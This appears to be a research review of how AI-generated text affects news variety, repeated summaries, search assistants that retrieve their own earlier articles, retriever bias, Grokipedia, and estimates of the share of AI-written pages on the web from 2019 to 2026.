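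Researchers grouped 104,761 Danish online news articles from 2022 by story. In each simulation, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with AI rewrites of other articles on the same story, each in the style of the outlet whose article it replaced. To measure variety, they converted every article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were. The maximum similarity is 1, and lower values mean more varied coverage.

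The original articles had an average similarity of 0.838, partly because many Danish outlets reprint text from the news agency Ritzau. Similarity fell to 0.809 when DeepSeek's rewrites replaced half of the articles, but the rewrites omitted many of the names and numbers in their sources. In a separate comparison using 1,700 Ritzau stories, DeepSeek left out 25.4% of the named people, places and organisations, while journalists adapting the same stories for the same outlets left out 11.8%.

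News coverage can become more varied while losing information. Suppose five newspapers print the same agency report, which names ten people, so their coverage has no variety. Two of the papers then replace the report with AI rewrites, each of which drops three names and changes the wording. The coverage is now more varied, but it contains no new information, and readers of those two papers learn about seven people instead of ten.

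The Danish data fit this explanation. In the simulations with half the articles replaced, GPT-4o's rewrites stayed close to their source articles, with a similarity of 0.914. They were less similar to the other human-written articles on the same story (0.731) than the human-written articles were to one another (0.769). The conditions that added the most variety also tended to lose the most names and numbers.

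When Johansen and Baumann removed the articles based on agency text, the remaining coverage was already more varied, with a similarity of 0.762. Rewriting single articles then made the coverage more similar, because fairly uniform AI text replaced articles that had differed from one another.

The prompt also affected the results. The main prompt asked for a restructured article in the outlet's own style, and removing the request to be different cut the gain in variety by roughly half. The main prompt may also make the comparison with journalists unfair, since someone who lightly edits an agency report will keep more of its names. Prompts that asked for minimal edits or for the facts to stay intact reduced the losses.

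The gain in variety may not last. Johansen and Baumann ran one simulation for three rounds, replacing half the articles each round and letting the model rewrite earlier AI articles. Similarity fell to 0.809 after the first round but had risen to 0.821 after the third. By then, most comparisons were between two AI-written articles, which resemble each other more than an AI article resembles a human one.

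### Four qualifiers and several summaries

Even a small chance of losing a qualifier adds up if people summarise summaries. Take an invented trial result: "In adults over 65, 20 mg a day for 12 weeks may lower blood pressure." It has four qualifiers, which are the population, the dose, the duration and the uncertainty expressed by "may". We assume that each has a probability of 0.8 of surviving any one summary and that all losses are independent. The 0.8 is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measured rate. The probability that all four survive n summaries is then

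0.8^(4n)

The last column repeats the calculation with a probability of 0.95.

| Summaries | One particular qualifier survives | All four survive | All four survive, at 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 66% |
| 3 | 51% | 7% | 54% |
| 5 | 33% | 1% | 36% |

In practice, a model is unlikely to drop each qualifier independently. It might copy the whole sentence or replace it with "the drug lowers blood pressure", so that the qualifiers survive or disappear together. The chance that all four qualifiers survive three summaries would then rise from 7% to 51%, but the chance of losing all four would also rise, from 6% to 49%.

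A tight word limit could have the opposite effect, because keeping the dose leaves less room for the duration. In the extreme case, a model drops one of the four qualifiers in 80% of summaries and none in the rest. Each qualifier still has a 0.8 probability of surviving, but all four survive a single summary only 20% of the time.

Losses can also be correlated across summaries. If models always keep the same 80% of qualifiers and drop the rest, all the losses occur in the first summary, and the chance that all four qualifiers survive stays at 41% however many summaries follow.

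### Summaries of summaries

Few experiments test summaries of summaries over several rounds, so the claim that research findings steadily lose their qualifiers is mainly extrapolated from single summaries. The chains of edits and translations in the previous section don't test this claim, because their instructions were to preserve the whole text.

In the closest study, *Lost Before Translation*, researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word article about a library renovation and asked it to pass on the important parts, then repeated the request on each output for a total of 100 steps. They ran this chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. About nine typically survived, filling only about 50 words. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text barely changed.

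Hedges had a half-life of one step, meaning each had a 0.5 probability of surviving each summary. The article's only duration also disappeared within a few steps, while quantities had half-lives of more than 100 steps. If the invented trial result behaved the same way, "may" would probably be the first qualifier to disappear, and the dose would last much longer. This inference is weak because it rests on one short article with only two hedges.

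Repeated summarising could also make claims sound less certain. In another experiment, the researchers started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, the tentative texts had become more assertive and the most assertive ones more cautious, until all ten expressed a similar, moderate level of confidence. A weak finding and a well-established one could therefore end up sounding equally reliable.

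Disagreement was also often lost. When the original text presented three perspectives on data privacy, the final versions kept fewer than one on average, and only 59% still acknowledged that the issue involved trade-offs.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* tested shorter chains in which a model paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. For sentences from radiology reports, which contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty, the changes continued to accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five rounds would have been 67%. Extrapolating from a single round would therefore have overestimated the damage in both cases, although paraphrasing is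 less likely than summarising to remove qualifiers.

*ConCise* (2026) applies the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing a text can't add information about its source that the text no longer contains. The inequality doesn't give a rate of loss. If a model builds each summary from the previous one plus new documents, a lost fact can return only if a later document repeats it. *ConCise* therefore has the model write its conclusion from each round once and add later conclusions below it, without summarising the earlier ones again. Each conclusion keeps any mistakes it started with, but later rounds don't add more to it.

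## Search assistants that draw on AI-written pages

A search assistant can pick up a new page within days, while retraining a model usually takes months. Because the new page doesn't change the model itself, the damage is also easier to undo. A page that drops out of the search results stops influencing answers unless other pages have copied it, but removing one page's influence from a trained model is very hard.

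Druck and Smith call this loss of variety in search-based answers *RAG collapse*. In August 2026 they published 1,528 simulations in which a model retrieved *self-authored references*, articles it had written from its own earlier answers. The simulations covered 1,019 questions and used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Collapse occurred in 79.6% of the simulations.

### Three ways to feed answers back

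Each simulation began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In the first round, the model answered the question ten times using these pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer. The three designs differ in how the articles enter the next round:

- *Replace All* discards every reference after each round and uses ten rounds of new articles.
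- *Replace One* swaps a single reference for a new article each round and runs for 20 rounds, so the original pages are all gone about halfway through.
- *Search* keeps the original pages in a pool, adds one article per round for 30 rounds, and lets a search tool pick the ten most relevant passages.

Most of the questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. For these *entity questions*, a round counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. *Editorial questions*, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?", have no list to compare, so GPT-5.2 checked 10 of the 45 possible pairs of answers. The round counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged every one of those pairs to be paraphrases. This test is slightly lenient, because a random sample of ten pairs would miss a single differing answer about 8% of the time.

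The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles, and in the last round. The model is GPT-5.2 Chat, which ChatGPT used at the time.

| Design | Entity questions, first round | Entity questions, last round | Editorial questions, first round | Editorial questions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
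| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Replace All and Replace One start from the same pages, so the gap between 30% and 21% is due to chance. Small differences between the designs therefore mean little. Across all 1,528 simulations, about 8% collapsed in the first round. Control runs without self-authored articles did not collapse.

Other models gave similar results. With Replace One, 92% of entity questions collapsed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. The overall rate of 79.6% depends mostly on the Search design, the most realistic of the three. About two thirds of the simulations used this design, and 75% of those simulations collapsed.

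### The best Twitch streamers

One question, about people who broadcast live on the video site Twitch, was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The starting references included Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels and several articles with rankings. All of GPT-5.2's first ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc, and two named Squeezie.

By the fifth round of Replace One, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, while Ninja, whom many of the first answers had named, had disappeared. Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, and different streamers survived each time, so the final list depended partly on chance and can't be read as a consensus of the sources. Across the entity questions, even entities named in every first-round answer had a 7–10% chance of disappearing by the end.

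When Druck and Smith ran Replace All on a question about the best video games, the answers no longer disagreed by the fifth round. Random sampling alone would not remove disagreement this fast. Suppose that ten new articles replace all the references each round, and that every answer copies its list from one article picked at random. If half of the first answers name a streamer, two answers will disagree about including him about half the time. That rate falls by a tenth each round on average, so it would still be about a third in the fifth round.

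One reason for the speed is that the models exaggerated whatever was common in their references. Once about five of ten references mentioned something, further mentions hardly increased the number of answers that included it. The models also relied heavily on their own articles.

### Why one article can be enough

By the second round of Replace One, when the model had written only one of its five to ten references, the share of entity questions that had collapsed had risen from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every reference raised it to 28.7%, so a single article caused most of the increase seen with full replacement. The pattern was similar for editorial questions, at 50.9% with one reference replaced and 64.9% with all replaced, although many of those had collapsed at the start.

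Self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detection program classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written. AI writing in general therefore did not trigger the collapse. The program also classified nearly 40% of the original pages for these entity questions as AI-generated, yet hardly any of the questions had collapsed in the first round.

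Source quality does not seem to fully explain why self-authored articles were cited more often. GPT-5.2 rated every reference on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored higher on most, especially on answering the question directly. But when Druck and Smith compared only the 193 references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was still 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for original pages. In a regression controlling for all eight ratings, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to a reference's citation rate, while AI authorship added nothing.

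Druck and Smith interpret this as a preference for the model's own work, which earlier research had found in models that grade texts. Their tests don't show that the model recognises its own style. It may cite its own article because the article answers the same question from the same pages, and so matches what the model would have written anyway. Giving one model's articles to a different model would help to separate these explanations, but Druck and Smith leave that for later work.

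### What the simulations leave out

On the real web, a model would seldom find its own answer to an identical question, because people word their questions differently, edit what they publish and use several models. Druck and Smith could not identify which of the original references were self-authored, so it is unknown how often assistants retrieve pages they wrote themselves. Different models may still converge. Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which models that shared a collection of documents grew more alike over time.

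The simulations also add no new human pages. Druck and Smith left these out because they would have had to guess their number and content. A steady supply of new reviews or reporting could keep answers varied if the search tool picked them. Keeping the existing human pages in the collection was not enough, since the Search design kept all of them and answers to most questions still collapsed. This differs from training, where keeping the original data limited the error in many of the experiments. A model can be trained on the whole collection, but an assistant reads only the ten top-ranked passages, so human pages ranked below those have no effect on the answer.

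Assistants may have defences that the simulations lack. A search tool could filter out near-duplicates, or the operator could instruct the model to vary its answers. Druck and Smith tested neither. They doubt that filtering out AI-written pages would be enough, because a single missed article can start the process. A detector would also let through an article that a person wrote from a list ChatGPT had supplied.

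Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing company, and such companies benefit if clients believe that published articles can change what assistants say. In the study's favour, the raw data are public, and during 68 preliminary experiments they rejected several settings that made collapse faster, such as using the model's bare answers as references. However, GPT-5.2 judged whether answers matched even when it had written them itself. The collapse rates would be more convincing if a group without a commercial interest repeated the experiment.

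### When most of the pages are synthetic

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), by three researchers at the search company Naver, studies how synthetic pages compete with human ones in search results. The researchers took 1,000 search queries with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, write 20 articles per query, each combining several of the ten pages. They then added the articles to each query's pool of pages one at a time until 67% of the pool was synthetic.

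They ranked the documents separately with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how well its words match the query, and with GPT-5-nano. The same model then answered the query from the top ten documents.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of the top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
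| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic articles were overrepresented in the top ten search results, but the accuracy of the answers barely changed. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most of the evidence had changed. The articles ranked well partly because the experimenters told the model to write as a specialist in search rankings and gave it distinctive keywords from the original pages.

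The synthetic articles were also more accurate than the pages they replaced. A stronger model judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, perhaps because an article that combines several pages is more likely to include the right answer. If ranking had been independent of accuracy, the share of correct documents in the top ten would have risen from about 52% to about 64%. Answers improved by about 2.5 points at most, possibly because articles made from the same ten pages repeat the same facts and errors, so each additional article adds little new information.

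*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, documents of different genres improved a model's answers much more than the same number of copies or paraphrases did. With five varied documents, correctness rose by 0.11 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and small models gained the most.

Convergence can also do harm when a question has one right answer. Druck and Smith excluded such questions because users should get identical answers to them. Convergence is harmless if the sources are right, but if they share an error, rewritten copies of them add no page that disagrees, and the answering model has nothing to correct the error with.

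In a separate test, Yu and colleagues added misleading articles instead. GPT-5-nano wrote these without the original pages, then replaced facts in them with plausible false ones. The judging model still rated 38.4% of them correct, so many of the changes evidently left the relevant fact unchanged. With BM25, misleading articles made up 24% of the top ten results when they were half of the pool and 19% when they were two thirds. The GPT-5-nano ranker kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. The answering model rarely cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%.

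Obvious falsehoods were therefore easier to keep out than competent rewrites. However, the same small model wrote the false articles, ranked them and answered the questions, so the test provides little evidence about skilled deception. Neither test fed the answers back into the pool, so both measured only one pass through the loop.

An earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (2024), also found mixed effects. Adding a small amount of model-written text changed the results immediately and usually helped the search tool find correct documents. Final answers improved on one set of quiz questions but got worse on two others with most retrieval methods.

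### Search tools that favour model-written text

Many search tools now use a neural *retriever*, which turns the query and every document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers best match the query's. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers rank model-written passages above human passages with the same meaning, a tendency they called *source bias*. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) linked this bias to the low perplexity, or high predictability, of model-written text. Retrievers seemed to score more predictable text as more relevant.

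Two papers from 2026 suggest that neural retrievers learn their preference for AI-written text in training and don't have it inherently. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the earlier results, but noticed that all the affected retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. They tested retrievers before and after that training. Contriever clearly favoured human text before it and model-written text afterwards. Other retrievers, before the training, favoured one or the other depending on the dataset. Perplexity explained the preference poorly, since a perplexity measure based on the retrievers' own encoders matched relevance about as often as chance would.

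In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text on every dataset, although not all the differences were statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results, and one, BCE, usually favoured human text.

Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' bias towards model-written text to the training examples. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words than the rest, and model-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to favour these traits will also favour model-written text. Each trait was only weakly related to the retrievers' scores, so they are probably not the whole explanation. Balancing such traits in the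 training data reduced the bias, as did removing the corresponding component from the retriever's numbers.

This bias could create a second feedback loop. Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers trained on model-written passages became strongly biased toward them. If a search company updates its training data as AI text spreads across the web, its retriever may become more likely to select that text. Companies rarely disclose how they train their retrievers, so the size of the effect in commercial assistants is unclear.

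### AI-written pages among real citations

Druck and Smith also used the detector GPTZero to check how many of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions were AI-written, counting every page it labelled "AI" or "Mixed". The share was 38.9% in January 2026 (the same as the citation rate above, by coincidence) and 42.7% in June. In June, it was 45.8% for entity questions and 27.5% for editorial ones.

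Both shares are far above the 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos, of Northwestern University, found in their audit using the detector Pangram. Their figure ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. ChatGPT's figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted as human-written the pages they couldn't read.

The difference between the detectors probably explains only part of this gap. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran both detectors on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Each detector flagged about 70% of the articles, and the two agreed on 82%. Differences in the questions are a more likely cause. The Northwestern audit used questions about politics, health and the environment, while most of Druck and Smith's questions were about the best product, business or place, and companies have a reason to publish many cheap articles on that subject.

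In the Northwestern audit, the 25 most-cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. The rest came from more than 1,700 sites that the assistants cited less often. One of these, factually.co, had 28 flagged pages and calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". An assistant that cites such a site bases its answer on another AI tool's output.

Recent changes at ChatGPT may limit the recycling of AI-written text. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health agencies, regulators and research sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, while explanatory articles fell. Most answers to logged-out users of the free version involved no search, and such answers can't draw on a new page until a later model has trained on it.

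### Grokipedia

The best-documented case of assistants citing a machine-written reference work is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. The site opened with about 885,000 of them, and much of the content resembled Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) cites a review in which Taha Yasseri compared 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia.

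Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by AI assistants, most of them by ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, 70 times as many, but it received an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Assistants therefore cited Grokipedia far more often than its human readership would suggest. The figures come from Ahrefs, another search-marketing company, and don't show whether the cited articles were accurate.

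Grokipedia can also add material that other sources lack. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still credits it with finding obscure details in remote parts of the internet. The case also does not meet Druck and Smith's definition of RAG collapse, because Grok wrote the articles but they were cited mostly by other companies' models.

Correcting a mistake in such a source can be difficult. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, found no article that had changed after 24 April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggested corrections were waiting for review in the pages they sampled. The site had not added SpaceX's stock-market debut of 12 June, although users had asked it to. Before the halt, Grok had usually decided on a suggestion within minutes, and automated accounts had submitted more than half of all edit requests. Monakhova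 (2026) reported in the Russian-language *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that the site later began updating articles again. In the months between, any assistant that cited Grokipedia relied on articles that nobody could correct.

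## How much of the public web is AI-written, 2019 to 2026

Grokipedia is openly machine-written, but most AI-written pages carry no label, so researchers estimate their number with detection programs. In 2022 the European police agency Europol expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, as Axios reported in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Measurements made in 2026 range from 10% to about 50%, mainly because some cover every page online and others only new ones, and some leave out pages with little text.

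### A sample of five million pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots of the web dated January 2019 to August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that also supplies much of the text used to train language models. A page was eligible if it had at least 500 characters, or about 80 English words, after software removed menus and other boilerplate. About 58% of archived pages were eligible.

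An estimated 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The *prevalence* is the true share of such pages, rather than the share that a detector flags. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The prevalence of AI text was 32.8% on English-only pages, 17.0% on pages with no English, and 20.2% on pages that mixed English with another language. The non-English figure is the least certain because the main detector caught only 36.3% of the non-English AI text in a labelled test set. Other versions of the statistical model gave non-English estimates from 13.3% to 18.4%.

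Visokay and colleagues also ranked websites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a website. The highest-ranked tier has about 900 sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI text. In the lowest-ranked tier, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for language, page length and domain type. The two lowest-ranked tiers accounted for 79% of the total increase since December 2021 but also hold 70.5% of the pages, so growth was only somewhat faster there than elsewhere.

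### From flagged pages to prevalence

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts that it flags wrongly. Flagged pages are a mixture of the two:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

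If a detector flags 10% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the prevalence is (0.10 − 0.011) / (0.80 − 0.011), or about 11%. The correction is small because the false positives and the missed pages nearly cancel out.

False positives can also greatly inflate estimates of AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on Open Pangram, a free version of the commercial detector Pangram. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages archived before 2022, when people still wrote nearly all web text. The researchers confirmed that these flags were errors by running Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, on 20,100 of the old pages, of which it flagged two.

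Nobody has a large sample of 2026 web pages known to be human-written, so when a detector flags more pages than it used to, there may be more AI text or the detector may be making more mistakes on current human writing. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change once, after 2021. Every version of their model that did this and also let prevalence vary over time gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. With fixed error rates, the estimate was 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift continuously, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. The published range of 22.9–24.4% is therefore too narrow, because it assumes the error rates changed only once.

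The researchers also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, but in recent snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

### Why Pew found only 10%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same detector and archive for the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation. They took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots. Open Pangram flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages, less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later.

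Pew's 10% is the share of pages flagged as AI-written, without correction for detector error, but that error can't explain the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Pew's false-positive rate was about 1%, judging by the pages it flagged from before ChatGPT. With the false-positive rate of 1.1% assumed in the example, the true prevalence could be 32.8% only if the detector's sensitivity were about 28%. Open Pangram's sensitivity on labelled English texts was between 66% and 100%, and even at 66% Pew's figure would rise only to about 14%.

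Page eligibility explains much more of the difference. Pew gave the detector the whole body text of each page, and its published method mentions no minimum length. If 58% of English pages have enough text to be eligible, and the detector would flag none of the others, then 32.8% of eligible pages is 19% of all English pages. If Pew's English pages include bilingual ones, the figure falls to about 16%. Visokay and colleagues make a similar calculation and get 13–19%. Pew's result of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

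The rest of the gap may come from what counts as AI-edited. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the cut-off. Pew Research Center chose 0.2 to match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3. Visokay and colleagues chose a cut-off that flagged 1% of human texts in a test set. Their set-up flagged about four times as many old English-language pages as Pew's did, so it was probably more sensitive to light editing too. In a test on essays written with AI help, it flagged at least a quarter of those in which AI had produced less than a quarter of the text. People use AI to outline, draft, rewrite and edit, as Axios noted in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), so any cut-off is partly arbitrary.

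Weighting probably matters little. Visokay and colleagues deliberately oversampled central sites, but they then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages. Pew used a simple random sample, which represents all English pages without weights.

Pew has the better check on recent pages. It ran Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages from seven snapshots and got similar totals, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. Visokay and colleagues used the commercial detector only on old pages and test sets. About 10%, Pew's figure, is the better estimate for an English web address picked at random, while a third is more plausible for an English page with at least a paragraph or two of text.

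Both studies found the same pattern across domain types, although their figures differ. The first column of figures is the corrected estimate for eligible pages in all languages in August 2026, and the second is the share of English pages in 2026 that Pew flagged.

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

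### New pages and old ones

A snapshot of the web includes pages written long before ChatGPT, so its share of AI text is much lower than the share among newly published pages. Open Pangram flagged 35% of the pages in Pew's July 2026 sample that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

Only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset. If dated pages were typical, the two Pew figures would imply that about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot were published after November 2022. If the actual share is higher, dated pages must contain more AI text than undated ones.

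Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35% in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, for English-language websites newly archived by the Internet Archive in mid-2025. They scored the longest paragraph on each page and skipped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. The match with Pew is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything published over more than three years, while theirs covers new sites at one point in time. Both studies also used detectors from the same company, so their estimates could share the same errors.

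*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by Druck and Smith's company, Graphite, gives the highest estimate. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-written if most of it appeared to be. The AI-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 49.6% in early 2025. It then stayed level for five quarters and was 49.9% in early 2026.

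A plateau like this could appear because detectors miss text from newer models. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) scored 15 pages from each of 117,069 websites with Binoculars and classified a site as mostly machine-written from the pattern of scores. Among newly archived sites, the share classified this way rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9% in 2026. But when they made 67 new sites with a commercial AI website builder in September 2026, their method detected none of them. The dip may therefore reflect models that are harder to detect, and He and Govindan treat all their figures as lower bounds.

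The plateau Graphite found is more credible. On average, each of its three detectors missed fewer than 2% of test articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But all the test articles were unedited, so the true share could still be rising if publishers are having people rework AI drafts.

Even if the flow has levelled off, the stock can keep rising. Suppose that new pages replace a fraction r of the archive each year and that half of them are AI-written. If the archive's AI share is S percent, it grows by

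r × (50 − S)

percentage points a year. Growth should slow as S approaches 50, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. Their English-only share rose by 10.8 points a year after January 2025, while averaging about 24%. This would require roughly 40% of the archive to be replaced every year, about twice the rate needed to explain the growth in 2023 and 2024. Either the archive began to turn over much faster, or AI text kept spreading on pages that Graphite's sample leaves out, such as shop listings, business home pages and old pages that their owners have rewritten.

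### Pages that people actually find

He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. In a page count, each of these posts has the same weight as a widely read news report.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers pages that people are more likely to see. In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms. Its detector classified 14% of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. Among articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, the share was 18%. The detector mislabeled 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of AI-generated ones. Correcting for these errors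 lowers the estimates to about 10% for all articles in the search results and 3% for those in first place.

Search results contain many old articles, which again explains part of the difference between this 10% and the 50% among new articles. The difference therefore doesn't show that Google screens out most AI text. In a fairer comparison of AI and human pages that ranked for the same search term, the human pages still ranked significantly higher.

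Bing seems to distinguish less between mostly machine-written sites and others. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it in 2025 and found that mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest. Although such sites made up only 13.6% of the sites they could classify, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of searches.

Link structure gives another rough measure of exposure. The most central tier in the study by Visokay and colleagues has about 4% of the eligible pages but 30% of the total PageRank. Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of page count lowers the overall figure from 23.6% to between 16% and 21%. Someone clicking random links would land on AI text roughly that often. Real readers also spend much of their time in apps and on social media, which Common Crawl mostly can't reach.

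### Six tests of what AI text has changed

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common claims about the effects of AI text on the web. For each of 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, they calculated the share of AI text and a measure related to each claim. They then checked whether each measure rose and fell with the share of AI text.

| Claim | What they measured | Correlation | p-value | Supported? |
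|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less diverse | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | yes |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 | yes |
| False statements become more common | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 | 0.27 | no |
| Pages link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | no |
| Text becomes padded | How far a file can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | no |
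| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | no |

The two positive results are too strong to be explained by chance across six tests, but the correlations alone can't establish that AI text was the cause. The AI share rose from 2022 to 2025, so it would correlate with anything else that rose over those years. Comparing AI and human pages from the same months is more informative. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for human pages, and the average similarity between pages was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages.

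These differences may come partly from who uses AI, since sales copy is cheerful whether a person or a machine writes it. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in their general web sample and 60% of the others. The similarity scores also compare random pages on unrelated subjects, so they show that AI pages are somewhat more alike in topic or wording, but not that they offer fewer viewpoints on any one topic.

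The negative results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The accuracy test was especially small. GPT-4o-mini picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. The Decoder noted in *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* that this test covered only about 250 websites. That is fewer than eight a month. If 5% of claims were false, a typical month would have contained about two false ones, and chance alone could double or halve that. The method also ignored claims too vague to check.

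The result on style should be read with similar caution, as overlap in three-character sequences is a crude measure of style. In a survey that accompanied the tests, 83% of US adults agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing, more than agreed with any other claim. Bestvater and colleagues found clear changes using simple word counts, without relying on a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Most of the rise in em dashes came after the period that Dolezal and colleagues studied.

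### What prevalence leaves out

A detector classifies the wording of a page and can't identify where its content came from. If a plumber asks a chatbot to tidy up a description of his services, the page adds to the prevalence of AI-written text, even though the information is his and may be new to the web. A journalist who takes a wrong date from a chatbot but writes the article herself recycles machine-written content without adding to that prevalence. To demonstrate recycling, researchers would have to trace a claim or passage from one model's output into a later text, index or training set.

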